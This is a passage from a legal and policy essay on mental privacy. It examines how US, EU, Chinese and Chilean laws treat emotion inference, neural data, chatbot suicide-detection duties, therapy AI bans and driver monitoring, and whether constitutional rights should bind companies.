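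It is unclear whether employees can enforce the law themselves. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that a Senate committee removed their right to sue, but the final text still lists employees among those who may recover the penalty. A court will probably have to decide what that provision means.

### Federal law and the states

Congress has done less. In September 2025 Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the MIND Act (Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act). The bill would tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study how the law should treat neural data and report within a year, but it would not regulate companies directly.

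The study would also cover other data that can reveal mental states, such as heart rate and eye movements, so it would have a wider scope than the state laws. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

For now the FTC can act only under its general power to punish unfair or deceptive practices. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, notes that this power can cover neural data but that the agency has to proceed case by case. The power, which Congress granted in 1938, can still be effective. In 2023 the FTC made the online therapy company BetterHelp pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' health information with Facebook and other advertising platforms after promising to keep it private.

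The House of Representatives and President Trump have both tried to limit state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws.

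Of the laws in the table, AB 1883 would be an obvious target for a ban like the House's, because it applies only to surveillance tools that use AI. The neural data laws would be more likely to survive, because they apply whether or not a company uses AI. A legislature that wants its law to outlast a federal override might therefore do better not to mention AI.

Putting the protection in a state constitution would not stop Congress from overriding it. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over "any Thing in the Constitution or Laws of any State". For example, Kentucky's constitution calls the right to a jury trial "inviolate", and the state's highest court relied on that right when it refused to enforce arbitration agreements that relatives had signed for nursing home residents. In 2017, the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act, an ordinary statute, overrode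 the Kentucky rule.

A federal statute could therefore override California's constitutional right to privacy where it restricts private companies' use of AI, just as it could override AB 1883. Congress would find it harder to override limits on a state's own officials, such as those that Montana's constitution places on its police. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that Congress can override state law only with rules that govern private parties, and cannot tell states which laws to have. Trump's order also excluded states' own use of AI from the override it told officials to draft.

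State constitutions protect people more securely from state governments than from companies. Congress could not override a federal amendment, but the amendment would need the approval of 38 states, and only four states had added neural data to their privacy laws by the end of 2025.

### Old laws and new ones

Several of the laws that regulators have used against these practices are old and general. The Myndoor warning relied partly on a statute from 1970, the Hungarian fine on a regulation from 2016, and the BetterHelp case on a power from 1938. None of these laws mentions emotion recognition. Statutes written for AI or brain data have so far led to a supporting argument in Italy and some inspections in Denmark, but no known fine.

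This fits Bennett Moses's view that most new technology does not need a new law. It gives less support to the claim that statutes work because legislatures keep updating them. The newer laws do add protection, however. Under the GDPR, a company can try to justify scoring its staff's emotions by obtaining consent or giving better notice, whereas the AI Act bans the practice regardless, apart from the two exceptions.

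Opponents of statutes are right that legislators can easily postpone them. Colorado, like the EU, has done so. It passed a general law on high-risk AI in 2024, covering hiring among other decisions, and in August 2025 it moved the starting date from February to June 2026, before any company had to comply. But legislators can also delay protection under a constitutional clause that leaves the details to them. Chile's Congress has not yet passed the statute that would create duties under its clause.

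Evidence on whether statutes resist weakening is limited, since most of these laws have been in force for less than two years. The GDPR is a better test. It has applied since May 2018, court rulings have expanded its protection of sensitive data, and technology companies have had strong reasons to want it changed. The pending proposal is the first serious attempt to narrow its definition of personal data.

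## What a strong right would block, and whom it would bind

China and several American states passed laws requiring companies to watch for certain mental states while EU legislators were postponing safeguards for emotion recognition. A constitutional right to mental privacy could block such laws, along with some uses of the technology in medicine and transport. Its reach would depend on whether courts could weigh it against other interests and whether it bound companies as well as governments.

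### Chatbots that must look for signs of suicide

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can keep up a relationship with a user. To offer one, an operator must have a protocol that stops it from producing content about suicide and refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone, and must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thinking. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

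Other states have similar laws. New York's *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts that users express. Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), which takes effect in January 2027, also covers signs of eating disorders. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with such laws, all of which require crisis protocols. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend theirs to threats against other people.

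China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, go further. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a companion service that detects suicidal intent must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. It must also remind users who seem too dependent on it that they are talking to an AI. An earlier draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence directly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

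A user who types "I want to kill myself" has disclosed the thought, but a user who says goodbye and mentions giving away her dog has disclosed much less. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that the California law defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation", so operators must decide which signs count. It also warns that operators may have to keep chat logs and draw sensitive inferences from them, which could conflict with their duties under privacy law.

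Most alarms for suicide risk will be false because few users are at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector finds 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 at risk and 9,985 others, so only about 12% of its flags would be right. In California, a false alarm means that someone sees a hotline number they don't need, while in China it could lead to a call to the user's parents.

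Courts that apply a balanced right to such a law usually ask three things:

1. Legality: does a law authorise the interference, clearly enough for people to foresee it?
2. Necessity: does the interference serve a legitimate aim that a milder measure could not achieve as well?
3. Proportionality: do the benefits justify the harm to the people affected?

California's rule would probably pass. Its vague terms are a weakness on legality, but a referral is a mild measure, and operators could detect the signs during a conversation and keep only a count. China's duty to contact a guardian is harder to justify, since some teenagers are in distress because of their parents. A court might uphold it only for an immediate danger to life.

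An absolute right that covered intentions would forbid software to estimate suicidal intent from indirect signs, however many lives the software saved. Operators could still respond to what users openly said. Muñoz's argument supports a narrower absolute right, which protects politics, religion and values and would not restrict suicide prevention.

Horiuchi's scheme normally bans automatic intervention without consent. Displaying a hotline number probably would not count as such an intervention, but automatically calling a relative could well count.

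### Therapists who may not detect emotions

Illinois took the opposite approach to therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, signed in August 2025, bars licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) presents the law as protection for patients.

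Suppose a therapist wants software that compares a patient's voice from month to month and warns her if his depression seems to be returning. An Illinois law forbids this even with the patient's consent. The law's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so a psychiatrist can apparently use the same software. The law also exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a wellness app can probably go on tracking its users' moods, even though they are less able than the therapist to notice when the software is wrong.

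Supporters of the ban can point out that depression detectors often fail outside the clinic where they were trained, as the German voice models did. Therapists might also trust a score more than their own judgment. But a duty to validate the software and let the therapist overrule it would address both worries and still let patients benefit from any tool that worked.

California may require AI to detect mental states in one setting and forbid it in another. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) analysed a bill that would bar anyone from using AI in therapy to detect emotions or mental states or to assess how urgent symptoms are. If it passed, therapists could not use software to detect suicidal messages, even though SB 243 requires companion chatbots to react to them.

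Colorado avoided the contradiction. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) copied the Illinois ban when introduced in February, but the version the governor signed on 3 June omits the ban and expressly allows therapists to use mood rating scales and symptom tracking. Five days earlier, the governor had signed a chatbot law, as Colorado House Democrats' *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill* (2026) reports. That law requires a protocol for users who write about suicide or self-harm, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*.

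Colorado's legislators took about four months to drop a ban that had seemed sensible in February. Dropping it would have been much harder if it had been in the constitution. An ordinary right to mental privacy would probably not have caused the problem, because patients can usually waive their own privacy. The Illinois statute is stricter about waivers than most proposed constitutional rights.

### Patients who cannot consent

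Chile's implementing bill requires explicit consent before anyone uses neurotechnology on another person. In 2021 Ruiz and colleagues argued that this would condemn some patients to isolation and total dependence, as Belisario and colleagues report. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some patients are conscious but cannot speak or move.
2. A brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into words or commands, may be their only way to communicate.
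3. The bill forbids using one on a patient who has not consented.
4. These patients cannot express consent without the interface.

The problem may affect many people. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues tested 241 patients with brain injuries who showed no visible response to spoken instructions. When asked to imagine actions such as opening and closing a hand, 60 of them produced brain activity that suggested they had understood. Doctors could discover this only by inferring it from the brain activity of people who had not agreed to this.

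Belisario and colleagues add that the bill defines neurotechnology so broadly that it could restrict established treatments such as deep brain stimulation, electroconvulsive therapy and spinal stimulation for chronic pain. Surgeons also monitor the brain during operations, and a doctor treating a severe stroke often cannot wait for consent. Most of these examples involve acting on the nervous system or checking that it works, so they are objections to the bill's definition more than to a right against mind-reading.

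Chile's 2012 law on patients' rights barred scientific research on people with mental or intellectual disabilities who could not express their wishes, and researchers complained that it obstructed studies of dementia. Belisario and colleagues cite the law as a warning about strict consent rules.

Legislators could answer most of the objection by letting a relative or legal guardian consent and by adding an exception for emergencies. The Chamber of Deputies can still amend the bill. A guardian's consent should probably cover only what the patient needs in order to communicate. Once she can answer yes or no, doctors can ask her whether she wants to continue.

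A balanced right would allow such exceptions, since the interference serves the patient and nothing milder would work. An absolute right with the patient's own consent as its only exception would prevent doctors from finding out what she wanted. Drafters who want an absolute rule would do better to prohibit particular purposes, such as interrogating a patient about a crime.

### Tired and distracted drivers

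Some cars already estimate their drivers' mental states. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has had to include a system that detects when the driver is drowsy, often from their steering, and warns them. Since July 2026, every new car has also needed one that does the same for distraction, usually by tracking the driver's eyes.

Under the EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation, the systems may not record continuously, must delete data immediately after processing and may not make the data available to third parties. With those limits, the rule would easily survive a balanced right. Muñoz's bus driver would be in a weaker position if the company stored the recordings and used them to decide whom to dismiss. A court could allow the warning but forbid the company from keeping the recordings.

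Whether an absolute right would block driver-monitoring systems depends on how it defines a mental-state inference. Muñoz doesn't count fatigue as a thought, and the European Commission treats it as a physical state. Distraction is harder to classify, because a system that warns about it estimates what the driver is attending to, and Horiuchi's definition of a mental-state inference includes attention. An absolute right with that definition would prohibit a device that beeps when a driver looks at a phone for too long.

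### When the inference counts as speech

In the United States, a company could argue that the First Amendment protects its right to infer what people feel and to share the result. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Vermont pharmacy case, where it wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". A vendor of personality scores could reason as follows:

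1. "Emotionally unstable" is information, or at least an opinion, about an applicant.
2. Creating and selling information is speech.
3. A law that bans the score because of what it expresses regulates speech by its content.
4. Courts strike down most laws of that kind.

The second and third steps are open to challenge. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a builder was bankrupt. The Supreme Court gave the report less protection than speech on public matters. A score that a vendor sells privately to one employer looks much like that report. In 2021 an Illinois judge let a lawsuit continue against Clearview AI, which had built a face recognition database from online photographs. The judge accepted that the First Amendment was relevant, but applied a lenient test and found that the state's biometric privacy law passed it.

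Vermont's law in *Sorrell* stopped drug companies from using the pharmacy records for marketing but let others use the same records for different purposes, and the Court objected that it singled out certain speakers. The Court indicated that a broad privacy rule with a few narrow exceptions would have been easier to defend. A general consent requirement for mental-state inferences may therefore be legally safer than a ban aimed only at advertisers.

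Rules on hiring are safer still, because they regulate conduct. The Court noted in *Sorrell* that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can also require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. By the same reasoning, a state could forbid employers to reject applicants because of a personality score even if it could not ban the score itself.

Laws that require inference could also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the part of a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation. SB 243 also requires public reports, though they concern numbers and procedures more than opinions. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill, it cited two other laws that courts had already blocked.

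A state constitution cannot override the First Amendment. A federal amendment would have equal rank, but it would not automatically prevail. The Twenty-First Amendment gave the states wide power over alcohol, yet in *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* (1996) the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising liquor prices because it violated free speech. An amendment on mental privacy would need to state that it limits the speech of private companies.

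Such a clause could also restrict journalists. Suppose a reporter uses software to compare a president's speeches over ten years and publishes evidence of cognitive decline. An absolute right that bound private parties would forbid the article, while a balanced one would let a court weigh the public's need to know. Many people would oppose an amendment that threatened such reporting.

### Governments, companies and families

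Companies draw most of the inferences in these cases. In Chile, a user can bring a constitutional complaint against a company directly in court, as Girardi did against Emotiv. If a chatbot company secretly compiled a profile of a user's moods, the user would probably rely on the older rights to privacy and psychological integrity, because the profile would come from messages and not from the user's brain.

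An American user cannot bring such a complaint under the federal constitution. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bind YouTube, despite its size and its importance for public debate. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot with a billion users, so an amendment in the usual form would leave its maker free to profile those users.

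The same amendment could restrict a law that requires the company to look for signs of suicide risk. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required private railways to test their crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents. The Court treated the tests as government searches because the government had required them, but upheld them because safety outweighed the workers' privacy. A court applying an absolute right to mental privacy could not weigh safety against it.

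A right that binds only the government could therefore block a company from detecting suicide risk when a law requires it, but leave the company free to use the same detector to sell advertising. The table compares this right with one that also binds companies, and assumes that both cover inferences from any kind of data.

| Practice | Right binds only the state | Right also binds companies |
|---|---|---|
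| A law requires a chatbot to detect suicide risk | A court can review the law | A court can review the law and the company's methods |
| A company infers users' moods to target advertising | No constitutional limit | The company must justify it |
| A state university scores job applicants' personalities | The university must justify it | The same |
| A private firm scores them | No constitutional limit | The firm must justify it |
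| Police ask a company to search chats for criminal intent | The police must justify it | Both must justify it |

Police might also buy scores that a company had already produced for its own purposes. American courts have not settled whether buying data counts as a search, so an amendment would need to cover obtaining an inference as well as making one.

The European Union is closer to Chile on this point. In *Egenberger* (2018), a woman with no religion sued a Protestant charity in Germany that had not invited her to a job interview. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could rely on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination directly against the charity. The Court has not given every Charter right this effect. For personal data, though, the GDPR already binds companies in detail, so a European applicant would seldom need the constitutional argument.

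American statutes also apply to companies directly. California's law and the new laws in Washington and Oregon let injured users sue chatbot operators, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that the Oregon and Washington laws also regulate how companion chatbots keep people engaged. Washington's law, for example, requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating loneliness when a child wants to end the conversation. Such rules restrict manipulation even when nobody can prove that the system inferred anything.

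A right that binds private parties would also bind families. It could cover a mother who uses an app to check her teenage son's messages for signs of depression, or a man who asks a chatbot whether his sister's email sounds angry. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity, and a constitutional clause would need a similar exception or a legislature with the power to create one.
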